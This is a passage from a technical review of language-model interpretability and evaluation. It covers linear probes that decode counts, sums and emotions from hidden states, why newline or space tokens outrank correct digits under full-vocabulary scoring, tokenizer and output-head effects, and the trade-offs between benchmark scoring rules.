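Layer 0 here is probably the state after the first layer, since the embedding of a final token that is the same in every prompt could not predict anything. One layer may be enough for a rough count. Its attention step takes weighted averages over earlier tokens, which could give the share of tokens that are "cat", and a linear probe could combine that share with a signal for length. Counting is a form of addition, which a linear probe can do, so even a simple probe could do the last step of the count itself.

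Sun and colleagues tested directly whether Gemma holds the correct answer to addition problems internally. They chose 800 sums so that Gemma got the first digit wrong on half of them. A probe that copied Gemma's answer would be right about half the time, but their probes for the correct digit were over 90% accurate, so they must have been right on roughly 80% or more of Gemma's errors. They also tested whether the probes were recovering a result or adding the two numbers themselves. At layer 5, probes could already predict each digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe that could add should have predicted the sum there too. Probes for the sum did well only in much deeper layers.

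They conclude that the probes were not simply doing the arithmetic. They do not claim that the state contains a clean copy of the answer, and think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about it. However, the test depends on what a probe can learn from 560 training sums. A probe might fail to learn addition at layer 5 but succeed at a later layer, where the two numbers may be in a more convenient form.

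The AUC rises similarly on the logic task, from at most 0.60 through layer 4 to about 0.95 by layer 16. Garcia's curve has no such rise, so it lacks the evidence that made the other two cases persuasive. This doesn't prove that the probe relies on a correlate, since counting may need only a layer or two.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five chat models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word. Given ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. A probe for the count in the 1B model had an R² of −0.17 at the embedding and above 0.99 from layer 1 onwards. But the probe used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples and nothing else in the list, so the count always equaled the list length. Anything in the state that grows steadily with prompt length would give the same result.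 Lists of a fixed length with a varying number of apples would separate the two.

Probes can also be tested by changing the prompt format. Garcia wrote natural-language prompts as well as synthetic ones and found that the probe directions for the two sets had a cosine of only 0.114, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Garcia takes this to mean that the model stores counts separately for each format, but the cosine would also be low if each probe had picked up cues from its own templates. In the arithmetic study, by contrast, probes trained on bare sums still detected errors in the steps of worked word problems with over 80% accuracy.

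Garcia's probes failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with an R² close to zero, so they don't find an answer everywhere. But a probe that relied on length or word frequency would also fail there, because those features don't determine the answer to a word problem.

A sharper test would use two questions about the same passage, one about the cats and one about the dogs, so that the answer changes while the length and almost all of the wording stay the same. If the prediction at the answer position changed to match the question, something that merely correlates with the passage could not explain it. So far, Garcia has good evidence that something closely tied to the count can be decoded at the answer position, but weaker evidence that the model has worked out the answer to the question.

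### What a near-zero cosine can show

Garcia's explanation for the failure is geometric. For probe weights w and an output-head row r, the cosine is:

cos(w, r) = w · r / (‖w‖ ‖r‖)

The average absolute cosine between the probe and the rows for number tokens was at most 0.032 at any layer and averaged 0.016 across layers, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a direction nearly orthogonal to the digit rows.

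But the output head acts only on the final state. After layer 2, the state passes through 33 more layers, which can move the information into directions that align with the digit rows. Results on the natural-language prompts suggest that this happens. Their cosine was just as close to zero, at 0.015, yet Qwen3-8B gave the right count on 88.7% of them when it could write up to 15 tokens. A near-zero cosine at an intermediate layer can therefore occur whether or not the model answers correctly.

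The figure also depends on how one defines the direction. Ridge weights partly cancel out other variation in the state, so they may not point the way the state moves as the count rises. Differences between the average states for different counts measure that movement more directly. Garcia reports a cosine of 0.038 for these differences in the last few layers, about three times the random value and above the headline ceiling of 0.032.

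Orthogonality does have an exact meaning at the last step. The gap between two digits is

logit(4) − logit(5) = (w₄ − w₅) · h

where h is the final, normalised state. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, use this to divide the state in two. The part that lies along the differences between the answer tokens' rows can change how those tokens rank against one another, and the part at right angles to all the differences cannot. In earlier layers, as they note, the division is only a reference. Comparing a probe with single digit rows is less informative even at the end, because the rows resemble each other (their average cosine is 0.735) and whatever they share raises or lowers all the digits together.

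No layers follow the final state, so a classifier trained on it avoids the problem of later layers. Garcia's classifier picked the right digit on every test prompt, while the model's digit logits were right on 10%. Such a classifier has the same form as nine new digit rows with a constant added to each, so some set of rows could have produced the correct answers. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's finding that retraining the nine digit rows reached only 60.7% on the main counting prompts. The classifier's prompts may have been easier.

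Garcia also used the logit lens on 500 prompts to measure how often the right number ranked first at each layer among the tokens for the numbers 1 to 20. For the state averaged over the mentions, accuracy peaked at 23.4% at layer 21. For the last token of the prompt, it peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and was 38.6% at the final layer. Always guessing the same one of the six counts would score about 16.7%.

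Most of the successes came from small counts. By layer 30, the last-token lens was right on about 73% of prompts with counts from 1 to 3. Those prompts are roughly half of the total, so they contribute about 36 percentage points of the overall accuracy, which leaves very few correct results for counts of 5, 8 and 12.

Garcia's "fourfold gap" between an R² of 0.997 and an accuracy of 23.4% is not a valid comparison, because R² is based on squared error and accuracy is the share of right answers. The averaged state is also artificial, as Garcia acknowledges, because it doesn't occur at any single position in the model. The 98.7% and 13.7% at the answer position are a fairer comparison, because both are accuracies on the same kind of prompt.

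### Answers that reach the logits and still lose

A probe that beats the model's output does not show that the information is missing from the logits. In the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin between the two answers:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The margin was always positive, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. If valid conclusions had margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4, for example, a threshold of zero would give YES for all of them, while a threshold of 5 would give the right answers.

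The real margins overlapped more than this, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin to about zero and raising accuracy to 81.9%. The probe scored 0.964 and the margin scored 0.887, a difference that a better threshold could not recover.

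Moving the threshold doesn't always help. In one arrangement where the answers were the arbitrary letters A and B, the margin of the larger Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse order. In a maze task, where the 0.6B model had to track a position over four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so little could be recovered from either.

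Whisper's end token also carries a signal that reaches the logits. At the first output position, the end token's logit separated non-speech from speech with an AUC between 0.728 and 0.999, depending on the model version. Word tokens still scored higher, and Whisper small wrote words for 96.2% of the non-speech clips. Borodin and colleagues added 5 to the end token's logit, which cut that share to 24.3% but also left 7.4% of real speech clips with no transcript.

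A single threshold cannot separate more than two answers. Peng and Nuchged tested five speech language models, which take audio as input, on recognising four emotions in two collections of recordings. They compared four ways of getting an answer: the model's output, the highest of the four option logits, a classifier trained only on the differences between those logits, and a classifier trained on the whole final state. All four used the same position, and each classifier was tested on speakers absent from its training data. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten model-collection pairs, and the accuracy of two individual models on one collection.

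| | Model's output | Highest option logit | Classifier on option logits | Classifier on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 47.4% | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

The first two columns agree, so formatting tokens were not the problem. For Qwen2-Audio, reweighting the option logits could recover most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model favoured some options regardless of the recording. For Phi-4-MM, even the best reweighting gave accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, while predictions from the state were far more accurate.

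The same comparison would help in the counting study, but Garcia does not report it. If a classifier trained on the nine digit logits scored close to 98.7%, the digit rows would already pick up the count, and the error would lie in how the digits compare with one another. If its accuracy stayed near 13.7%, the digit logits would be missing the information, as Garcia argues.

### Whether the model uses the information

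To find out whether information in the model affects its answer, a tester has to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions. They replaced part of the model's state for one recording with the corresponding part from the other and let the model continue.

When the replaced part lay along the output-head rows for the four options, the answer changed 2 to 36 percentage points more often than after a random replacement of the same size. The next test replaced four directions at right angles to those rows, chosen because emotion was easy to decode from them. This changed the answer at most about 2 points more often than a random replacement did, and it significantly increased answers matching the other recording's emotion in only one of the ten cases. Although the emotion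 was decodable from these directions, the models made little use of them at that layer. Replacing only four directions could miss information that the models spread more widely.

Venkatesh traced the wrong counts of apples to feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked 12 highest among the numbers just before one late block, and 8 highest after it. The lens ranked 12 highest before the block for every list tested, from 8 to 15 apples, so this result does not support Venkatesh's claim that the block overwrites a correct count. Removing the block did not restore the correct answer at any list length, and with 8 apples it changed a correct answer to 7.

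The evidence from the 3B model is better. Venkatesh replaced the output of one late block with its average over prompts that listed unique words. Before the replacement, the model answered 14 for 10, 11 and 12 apples. Afterwards, it answered 11, 11 and 13 for those counts, and 8, 9 and 14 for 8, 9 and 15 apples. The answers followed the count again, so some information about the count was available to the rest of the model. The replacement may also have influenced the answers, since it came from lists of ten words that the model counts as 11.

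Garcia's probe-based interventions put the probe's prediction into the logits, so the model's accuracy matches the probe's whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. A test of use would shift the model's state along the probe direction, as if the passage had one more cat, and check whether the digit logits changed to match.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports | Example |
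|---|---|---|
| The probe scores well, but no input-only baseline exists for comparison | Something that varies with the answer is decodable | Entity counting in Qwen3-8B |
| The probe beats input-only baselines on held-out templates | The answer, or something close to it, is decodable and surface features alone do not explain it | Role-swapped conclusions in the logic task |
| The probe scores well, but a classifier on the candidates' logits does not | The state has information that the candidates' logits lack | Phi-4-MM on emotions |
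| One candidate always wins, but its margin separates right from wrong cases | The signal reaches the logits and the threshold is wrong | Qwen3-0.6B answering YES |
| The correct token beats every other candidate and loses to a non-answer | The logits favour the correct answer on that item, and only non-answers block it | 57.7% of list-length prompts in Qwen3-8B |
| The probe and the candidates' logits both score near chance | No sign of the answer in a form this probe can detect; it may be absent or take another form | The longer mazes |
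| Replacing part of the state moves the answer towards the replacement | The model uses that part of the state | Directions along the option rows in most of the speech models |
| Replacing a decodable part of the state leaves the answer alone | The model makes little use of those directions at that layer | Directions outside the option rows in the speech models |

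## Finding out why a newline or space scores highest

A newline or space can outrank the correct answer because it is the right next token, because the prompt makes other text more likely than an immediate answer, or because the output head gives it a high score in almost any text. Several of these causes can act at once, and their remedies differ. For example, adding a space to the prompt helps if the tokenizer puts one before every digit, but it doesn't help if the model is about to write an introduction.

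### When a space has to come first

Many vocabularies contain the same word twice, once with a leading space and once without. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "February", whose two versions are separate tokens with separate rows in the output head. Qwen's *Key Concepts* page shows " tokenization" splitting into " token" and "ization", with the space in the first piece. A word after a colon therefore doesn't usually need a separate space token.

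Digits work differently in Qwen. Its tokenizer first cuts text into chunks using a fixed pattern and then forms tokens only within each chunk. The code file *qwen2 tokenizer*, from a version of the tokenizer for the MindSpore framework, contains the pattern. A run of letters can include the space before it, but each digit is a chunk of its own. Applying the pattern by hand gives:

| Text | Chunks |
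|---|---|
| space + "cats" | " cats" |
| space + "4" | " " and "4" |
| space + "12" | " ", "1" and "2" |
| colon + newline + "4" | colon with newline, then "4" |

No token can cross a chunk boundary, so " 4" is never a single token in ordinary text. Documentation for the first generation of Qwen, hosted by Mintlify, also lists splitting numbers into single digits as a design principle. Garcia's token numbers for Qwen3-8B fit this, with one token for the space and one for each digit.

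If a document reads "Answer: 4", the token after the colon is the space, and a model that ranks the space first has made a good prediction. The probability of the whole string is:

P(" 4") = P(space) × P("4" | space)

In the cat example, the space has a probability of 29.2%. If "4" has a probability of 60% after the space, the string " 4" has a probability of 17.5%, compared with 2.0% for "4" directly after the colon. Full-vocabulary scoring at the colon uses only the 2.0%.

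The simplest test is to append the space to the prompt and measure both margins again. Another is to let the model output its top token, whatever it is, and read the logits at the next position. If an answer token ranks first there, the formatting token was only a separator. The extra token changes the model's state, so the digits may also rank in a different order.

The layout of Garcia's prompts fits this explanation. Full-vocabulary scoring failed on every list-length prompt, where English text normally has a space after the final "Count:". It mostly succeeded on the addition prompts, which have no spaces around the equals sign. Garcia does not report appending a space, but one run came close to the second test. Across 2,000 entity-counting prompts, the first token was never a digit, but a digit appeared within eight tokens on 99.7% of them, so the formatting tokens mostly delayed the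 answer by a few tokens. The first digit to appear was correct 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the top-scoring digit at the original position.

The last row of the table matters when a newline scores highest. Qwen's pattern keeps a colon and a newline directly after it in one chunk. If the vocabulary has a token for the pair, text with a line break after "Answer:" has no separate colon token at that point. In that case, a prompt that ends at the colon ends partway through a token. The tester should also try the prompt with the newline included, tokenizing the whole text again.

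### What one space does to accuracy

When answers are letters, a trailing space in the prompt can do harm, because the usual token after "Answer:" includes the space, as in " D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect on 15 models. One version of each prompt ended in "Answer:" and a separate space, and the scorer compared the tokens "A" through "D". The other ended at the colon, and the scorer compared " A" through " D". Both used restricted scoring, so no formatting token could be selected.

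On MMLU's 14,042 questions, all 15 models scored higher when the space and letter formed one token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, letter alone | Accuracy, space and letter | Calibration error, letter alone | Calibration error, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
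| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82% | 74.62% | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The scorer sorts the answers into ten bins by the probability of the chosen option. It then finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. If a model gives each answer in a bin a probability of 70% and gets 70% of them right, that bin has no error. Calibration error fell for 12 of the 15 models.

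Most of the gains are under three points, but they change which model comes first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads when the scorer uses the letter alone, and Qwen 2.5 72B leads when the scorer uses the space and letter together. On one of five other benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points.

The advantage of " D" over the bare letter held for Llama 3.1 8B in five other languages, with the options in different orders, and with five worked examples in the prompt (63.90% against 65.78%). When the model reasoned before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. Before these results, scoring the bare letter was a reasonable choice because the option list shows "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the start of a line, without a space, so the bare letters are the same tokens as those in the prompt. The two versions differ both in how the prompt ends and in which tokens the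 scorer compares, and the study does not show how much each contributes.

Under full-vocabulary scoring, the mismatch could be much more harmful. If the prompt ends at the colon and the answer set contains only "D", then " D" with a leading space counts as a non-answer even though it is the correct reply, and it can score higher than "D".

When *Mind the Gap* replaced the letters with numbers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with both ways of handling the space. Its tokenizer always separates the space from a number, so both versions gave the model the same tokens. According to *unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input*, a change to the model-running software llama.cpp, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 tokenizer patterns differ only in how they group digits. For both families, a prompt should therefore include the space before a number and leave it out before a letter.

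### When the prompt calls for something else first

After a question, a document might continue with an answer, a line break, a hint or another question. The probability of "4" is the probability that any answer comes next, multiplied by the share of "4" among the answers:

P("4") = P(answer set) × P("4" | answer set)

In the cat example this is about 5% × 36% = 2%. If a better prompt raised the first factor to 90% without changing the second, "4" would have 33%, but "5" would still score highest, with 44%.

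Few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one, are a common way to raise the first factor. If each example has a number straight after "Answer: ", the model is likely to put a number there for the real question too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), a study of why models give wrong answers to factual questions, used three few-shot examples. It reports that without them, base models frequently began with a word that introduced the answer, so the answer no longer came first.

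They also checked that the examples had worked by requiring the first token of fully correct replies to belong to an accepted answer more than 70% of the time. For their eight main models, it did so 96.3% to 100% of the time. They give no rate without examples, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The check also leaves out wrong replies, which may have opened with an introduction more often.

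An answer prefix works more directly. The tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "The number of cats is", and takes the logits after it. Cappelletti and colleagues call this output prefilling. *Mind the Gap* used it with chat models, starting each reply with "Answer:" and instructing the model to give only the letter.

Prefixes have a drawback if the model would otherwise have reasoned first. In the chat format, where Qwen3-8B opens with a reasoning marker, first-token accuracy on Garcia's counting prompts was about 22%, compared with 91% when the model could write a full reply. Forcing the first token to be a digit would fix the formatting problem, but it would also remove the reasoning that produced most of the correct answers.

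A better layout may not improve the ranking of the digits either. Garcia compared four formats, including one with a prefix in the model's turn, and digit accuracy stayed between 9% and 21%. Few-shot and step-by-step prompts scored at most 12.0% when the model had to answer at a single position. These tests probably scored only the digits. If so, they don't show whether the examples made a digit more likely than a newline.

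A tester can check for this cause by running the same passages with no examples, with examples in the intended layout, and with a prefix, recording the top token and the total probability of the answer set each time. Examples from another task with numerical answers are a useful control. If they raise the total as much as the counting examples do, the layout accounts for the increase, and the examples did not need to show the model how to count.

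### Long rows and short rows

If a newline still wins after these changes, the output head itself may favour it. The dot product that gives a logit can be written as:

logit(v) = ‖w_v‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(w_v, h)

The first factor is the norm (length) of the token's row. The second is the norm of the state, which is the same for every token at that position, so a token with a shorter row needs a larger cosine to reach the same logit.

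In Qwen3-8B, Garcia measured an average norm of 1.455 for the digit rows, 1.835 for the newline and 1.845 for the space, compared with 1.638 over the whole vocabulary. A digit therefore needs a cosine 1.835 / 1.455 = 1.26 times as large as the newline's to tie with it. If the newline's cosine is 0.100, the digit needs 0.126.

Digits can still score highest despite this handicap. Addition and list length use the same digit rows with the same norms, but full-vocabulary accuracy was 88.7% on one and 0% on the other. The difference must come from the states, which depend on the prompt.

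Garcia also replaced the state with 10,000 random vectors. No digit ever came first, and digits reached the top 100 in 0.33% of draws. The absence of first places is unremarkable, because if all 151,936 tokens had an equal chance, the nine digits together would be expected to come first in only 0.6 of 10,000 draws. Under the same assumption, at least one digit would reach the top 100 in at most about 0.6% of draws. That is less than twice the observed 0.33%, if the observed figure counts draws with any digit in the top 100, which the preprint does not specify.

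A model's states are far from random, because training adjusts them together with the rows. On real entity-counting prompts, the correct digit's reported rank was between 9 and 93 for every count. Results from random vectors are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the model reads a passage.

### What happens when the digit rows get longer

Garcia next lengthened the nine digit rows without changing their directions. Doubling their norms raised full-vocabulary accuracy from 0% to about 26.5%, and tripling them gave no further gain. Restricted accuracy in this run was 26.8%, so almost every item that had lost only to a non-digit was now right. (In the main comparison restricted accuracy was 13.7%, and Garcia does not explain why it was nearly twice as high here.)

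Multiplying a row by a number multiplies its logit by the same number. In the cat example, doubling the digit rows takes "5" from 15.1 to 30.2 and "4" from 14.8 to 29.6, so both pass the newline at 18.2. A digit with a logit of −2 would fall to −4. Lengthening a row raises its logit only if the logit is already positive, and the result suggests that the winning digits' logits were generally positive.

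A common factor also keeps the digits in the same order, so restricted accuracy is the upper limit. If each row had its own factor, two digits with similar logits could swap order, so Garcia's broader claim that restricted accuracy depends on directions alone isn't quite right.

Garcia concludes that the norms entirely explain the gap between the two accuracies. The experiment doesn't establish this, because doubling a large positive logit would lift it above the newline's regardless of why the newline was ahead. Rescaling would have the same effect if the space were winning only because Qwen separates it from the digit. Rescaling would also make digits win where a newline or a word is correct.

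A closer test would multiply the digit rows by 1.26 to match the newline's norm. That would be enough in the cat example, because "4" would reach about 18.7. Garcia reports only the larger factors.

Norms can also change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same vector to every row adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities the same but changes the norms. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) have norms of 1 and 2. Adding (3, 0) to both gives (4, 0) and (3, 2), with norms of 4 and about 3.6, so the first row now has the larger norm. Norms alone therefore cannot show that the output head favours a token.

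### Tokens that can never win

In an extreme case, a token cannot come first for any state. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey called this "stolen probability" in 2020. It happens when a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, with positive weights. The token's logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens:

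| Token | Row | Logit when the state is (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| newline | (3, 0) | 3 |
| space | (0, 3) | 3 |
| "The" | (−3, −3) | −6 |
| "4" | (1, 1) | 2 |

The row for "4" is a weighted average of the other three rows (4/9 newline, 4/9 space and 1/9 "The"), so it lies inside the triangle they form. Its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so no state can raise it above all three. Even a state that points exactly along the row for "4" gives it a logit of only 2, less than the newline and the space get. Doubling the length of the state doubles all four logits, which leaves the highest-scoring token unchanged.

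Moving the row for "4" to (2, 2) puts it outside the triangle. The state (1, 1) now gives the token a logit of 4, and it wins. The row's norm is 2.83, still less than the norm of 3 for the newline and space rows, so a token can win with a shorter row than its competitors.

A token that has won even once does not have this problem. Digits win on most of Garcia's addition prompts, so the digits that won there can also win elsewhere. For a token that never wins in the available data, a tester can use the token's own row as the state and check whether it scores highest. If the token is a digit whose row has a norm of 1.455, the newline would beat it in this test only if the cosine between their rows were above 0.79. If the token loses, another state might still make it win, and a linear program can search for one.

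An experiment by Ruscio and Thompson limits how many wrong answers could be due to tokens that can never score highest. They took questions on which the correct first token had lost to another word or number, and pushed the final state along the correct token's row until that token's support (the state's norm times the cosine) matched the median for the model's successful answers. The correct token then came first in 83.0% to 92.2% of these failures, depending on the model. Each of those tokens can evidently win, at least against other words and numbers, so at most 7.8% to 17.0% of the failures could be due to tokens that can't. In nearly all of the remaining cases the original competitor still scored higher, but a larger push might have changed that.

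### Why training might leave digits behind

Garcia also proposes how the digit rows became insensitive to the count. During training, a token's row moves towards the states that come before that token. Digits mostly appear in dates, numbered lists and similar places, so the states from those places have the most influence on the digit rows, and little in training aligns the rows with a direction that represents a count. Garcia argues that once a row is at right angles to the count direction, training no longer moves it towards or away from that direction.

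The last step does not follow. Let a be the component of the final state along the count direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the digit row's component in that direction is the average of:

(p(digit) − y) × a

Here y is 1 if the digit is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. The row's current angle does not appear as a separate factor. If the model gives "4" too little probability whenever a is large, the average is not zero and the row will move. A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, since counting passages may be so rare in the training text that the update is small.

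To test the explanation, Garcia retrained only the digit rows on two kinds of text. After 3,000 steps of arithmetic such as "3+4=7", their average cosine with the count direction had risen by just 0.0009, to 0.0096, and counting accuracy had fallen from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training on counting prompts raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy to 51.5%. (The preprint calls this a 3.2-fold increase, but it is 3.8-fold.)

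These results count against the idea that the model simply needs to see more digits, because counting examples changed the rows and arithmetic examples did not. However, the model was already good at simple addition, which may be why the arithmetic examples did not change them. The test also cannot show what happened during the original training.

Across 400 prompts on counting, arithmetic and random text, the digits 1 to 9 together had a probability of at most 1.5% in every category. This result may reflect the prompts more than the rows. It is hard to reconcile with the high full-vocabulary accuracy on addition unless the arithmetic prompts differed from those used to measure that accuracy. If they ended where a space normally follows, for example, we would expect the digits to have a low probability.

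### Separating a general preference from the particular item

Common tokens have an advantage before the model has worked out anything specific to the question. When a model has little information about what comes next, favouring frequent tokens lowers its loss. Ruscio and Thompson measured this by splitting the final state into an average over many prompts, h̄, and a deviation for the current prompt, Δh:

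logit(v) = w_v · h̄ + w_v · Δh

The first term is the token's baseline logit and the second is its contextual logit. Subtracting a competitor's logit from the correct token's splits the margin in the same way:

margin = baseline margin + contextual margin

They applied this to PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. The baseline gave the wrong token a higher logit than the correct one in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures. Averaged over all failures, the wrong token's lead was 1.1 to 2.0 logits. More common tokens also had higher baseline logits, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.57. The pattern persisted when they took the average state from unrelated Wikipedia text. Part of the bias towards the wrong token comes from how they chose the competitor, since the token that won an item is likely to have had a high baseline.

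The advantage of common tokens rarely decided the outcome on its own. Ruscio and Thompson estimated a direction in the output head associated with token frequency and removed the final state's component along that direction. The correct token then won in 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change of the same size. Raising the support for the correct answer, as in the earlier experiment, was far more effective.

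The study left newlines, spaces and punctuation out of its margins, so these figures compare only words and numbers. They do not measure how much frequency helps a newline outscore a digit. The same split can be applied when comparing a newline with a digit, and it can help separate the prompt's effect from a more general preference.

Suppose the newline leads "4" by 3.4 logits on one passage about cats. Averaging the final states over several hundred counting prompts with the same layout gives a baseline lead of 3.8. This passage therefore favours "4" by 0.4 relative to the average, so the newline's lead has little to do with the details of the passage. If the average state from ordinary text gives the newline a lead of only 1.5, the other 2.3 logits come from what the counting prompts have in common, and the layout is the first thing to try changing. If ordinary text already gives a lead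 close to 3.8, the preference for the newline is more general.

The calculation needs the correct final state. In an earlier version of their study, Ruscio and Thompson normalised this state twice, because the last entry in the software's list of internal states was already normalised. The top token computed from that state matched the model's actual top token only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Ruscio and Thompson corrected the error, which raised the match to 96% to 100% of the prompts checked, and withdrew one of their main conclusions.

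## Choosing which scores count as an answer

A better prompt can sometimes stop a newline from outscoring the correct answer. If the prompt must stay fixed, the tester can still change which scores the grader compares. The table lists the main scoring rules that don't require the model to generate a reply. V is the vocabulary, A is the answer set, K is the number of possible answers, ℓ(a) is the log-probability of the whole answer a, and length(a) is its length in tokens, characters or bytes.

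| Rule | Picks | Question it answers | Chance level | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vocabulary first token | largest logit(v), v in V | What would greedy decoding output next? | about 0% | Marks a favoured answer wrong because a newline or an opening word ranks first |
| Restricted first token | largest logit(v), v in A | Which answer token does the model favour if one has to come now? | 1/K | Returns an answer even when every answer is improbable |
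| Best of several spellings | answer whose best spelling has the largest logit | Which answer has the most probable single spelling? | 1/K | Changes with the list of spellings |
| Whole answer | largest ℓ(a) | Which answer text is the most probable continuation? | 1/K | Favours short answers and common wordings |
| Whole answer, length-normalised | largest ℓ(a) / length(a) | Which answer text is the most probable per token or character? | 1/K | Can favour long answers whose later words are easy to predict |

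The 1/K figures assume random guessing. A model that always gives the same answer is right whenever that answer is correct, which may be much more often than 1/K. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they left out both the passage and the question, two sizes scored 62.2% and the other two 37.8%, the same scores a model would get by always giving one answer or always giving the other. A score of 60% on BoolQ is therefore no evidence of reading comprehension, even though random guessing would score 50%.

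### Rules for a single token

Under full-vocabulary scoring, a token drawn at random from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary has a 1 in 151,936 chance of being the right digit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.4% on MMLU under this rule, which is well above chance for full-vocabulary scoring, though far below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

One answer can have several one-token spellings, such as "yes", "Yes" and " yes" with a leading space. Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, a study of scoring rules for vision-language models, give each answer y the logit of its best spelling:

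S(y) = max logit(v), over the listed spellings v of y

This rule scores "yes" and "no" using several spellings of each and picks the answer with the higher score. It was tested on 500 questions from POPE, which asks whether a given object appears in an image. Compared with scoring only the lowercase tokens "yes" and "no", the rule raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.0% for SmolVLM-256M and from 85.2% to 86.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but lowered it from 82.4% to 78.4% for TinyLLaVA-1.1B. The prompt stayed the same, so the changes come from the longer list of spellings.

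Taking the maximum also ignores that an answer's probability can be split across several spellings. Suppose "yes", "Yes" and "YES" have 10% each, and "no" has 15% with no other common spelling. The rule picks "no", but the model is twice as likely to output some form of "yes". Adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings would give the better answer here.

### How much probability the answers hold

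A model that gives A, B, C and D almost equal logits still scores about 25% under restricted scoring. Since the rule returns an answer however improbable the letters are as a group, a restricted accuracy needs the total probability of the answer set beside it:

total(A) = Σ p(v), with the sum running over every v in A

In the cat example this total is about 5%. Dividing each answer's probability by the total gives percentages that look more decisive than the model's output was. In an example from Ding (2026), in *JET*, two candidates with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25 after the division, although 92% of the probability was on other text. The result also depends on how the tester writes the list. If the first candidate appeared twice, the three entries would get 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14.

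Two models could both score 60% under restricted scoring even if the allowed answers receive an average total probability of 3% in the first and 98% in the second. The first model would rarely give an answer at that position if it wrote freely. A moderate average can also come from a mix of very high and very low totals, so it helps to report the share of items whose total falls below a threshold such as 10%.

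### Scoring the whole answer

Single-token rules work for digits and letters. When the answers are phrases, the grader can compare their summed log-probabilities:

ℓ(a) = Σ log P(a_j | prompt, a_1, …, a_(j−1))

Scoring each token at its own position in the answer requires the model to process every answer separately. A method that needs less computation takes the logits of all the answer's tokens from the first position, but this scores the "bath" in "whirlpool bath" as if it were the first word of the reply. Ma and colleagues tested four versions of this method, using the first token's logit, the last token's, their average or their sum. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored between 32% and 35% with all four, compared with 20% for guessing and 70.7% for its written answers.

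Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token can only lower the sum. The rule will often pick the shortest answer for this reason, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out. One remedy is to divide by length. Another is to subtract the answer's log-probability when the question is missing, which leaves the increase due to the question. The remedies can disagree, as these invented scores for "What should a person use to submerge themselves in water?" show:

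| Score | "puddle" | "whirlpool bath" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −3.0 | −7.7 | puddle |
| Per token (1 and 3 tokens) | −3.00 | −2.57 | whirlpool bath |
| Per character (6 and 14 characters) | −0.50 | −0.55 | puddle |
| Log-probability without the question | −6.5 | −13.0 | – |
| Increase due to the question | +3.5 | +5.3 | whirlpool bath |

Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the score depend on the tokenizer. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models can assign the same log-likelihood to every string and still get different scores because they split the strings differently. Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this problem. In EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, "acc" is accuracy based on the plain sum of log-probabilities, "acc_norm" divides that sum by the answer's length in bytes, and "acc_mutual_info"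 subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. Results from these three metrics aren't interchangeable.

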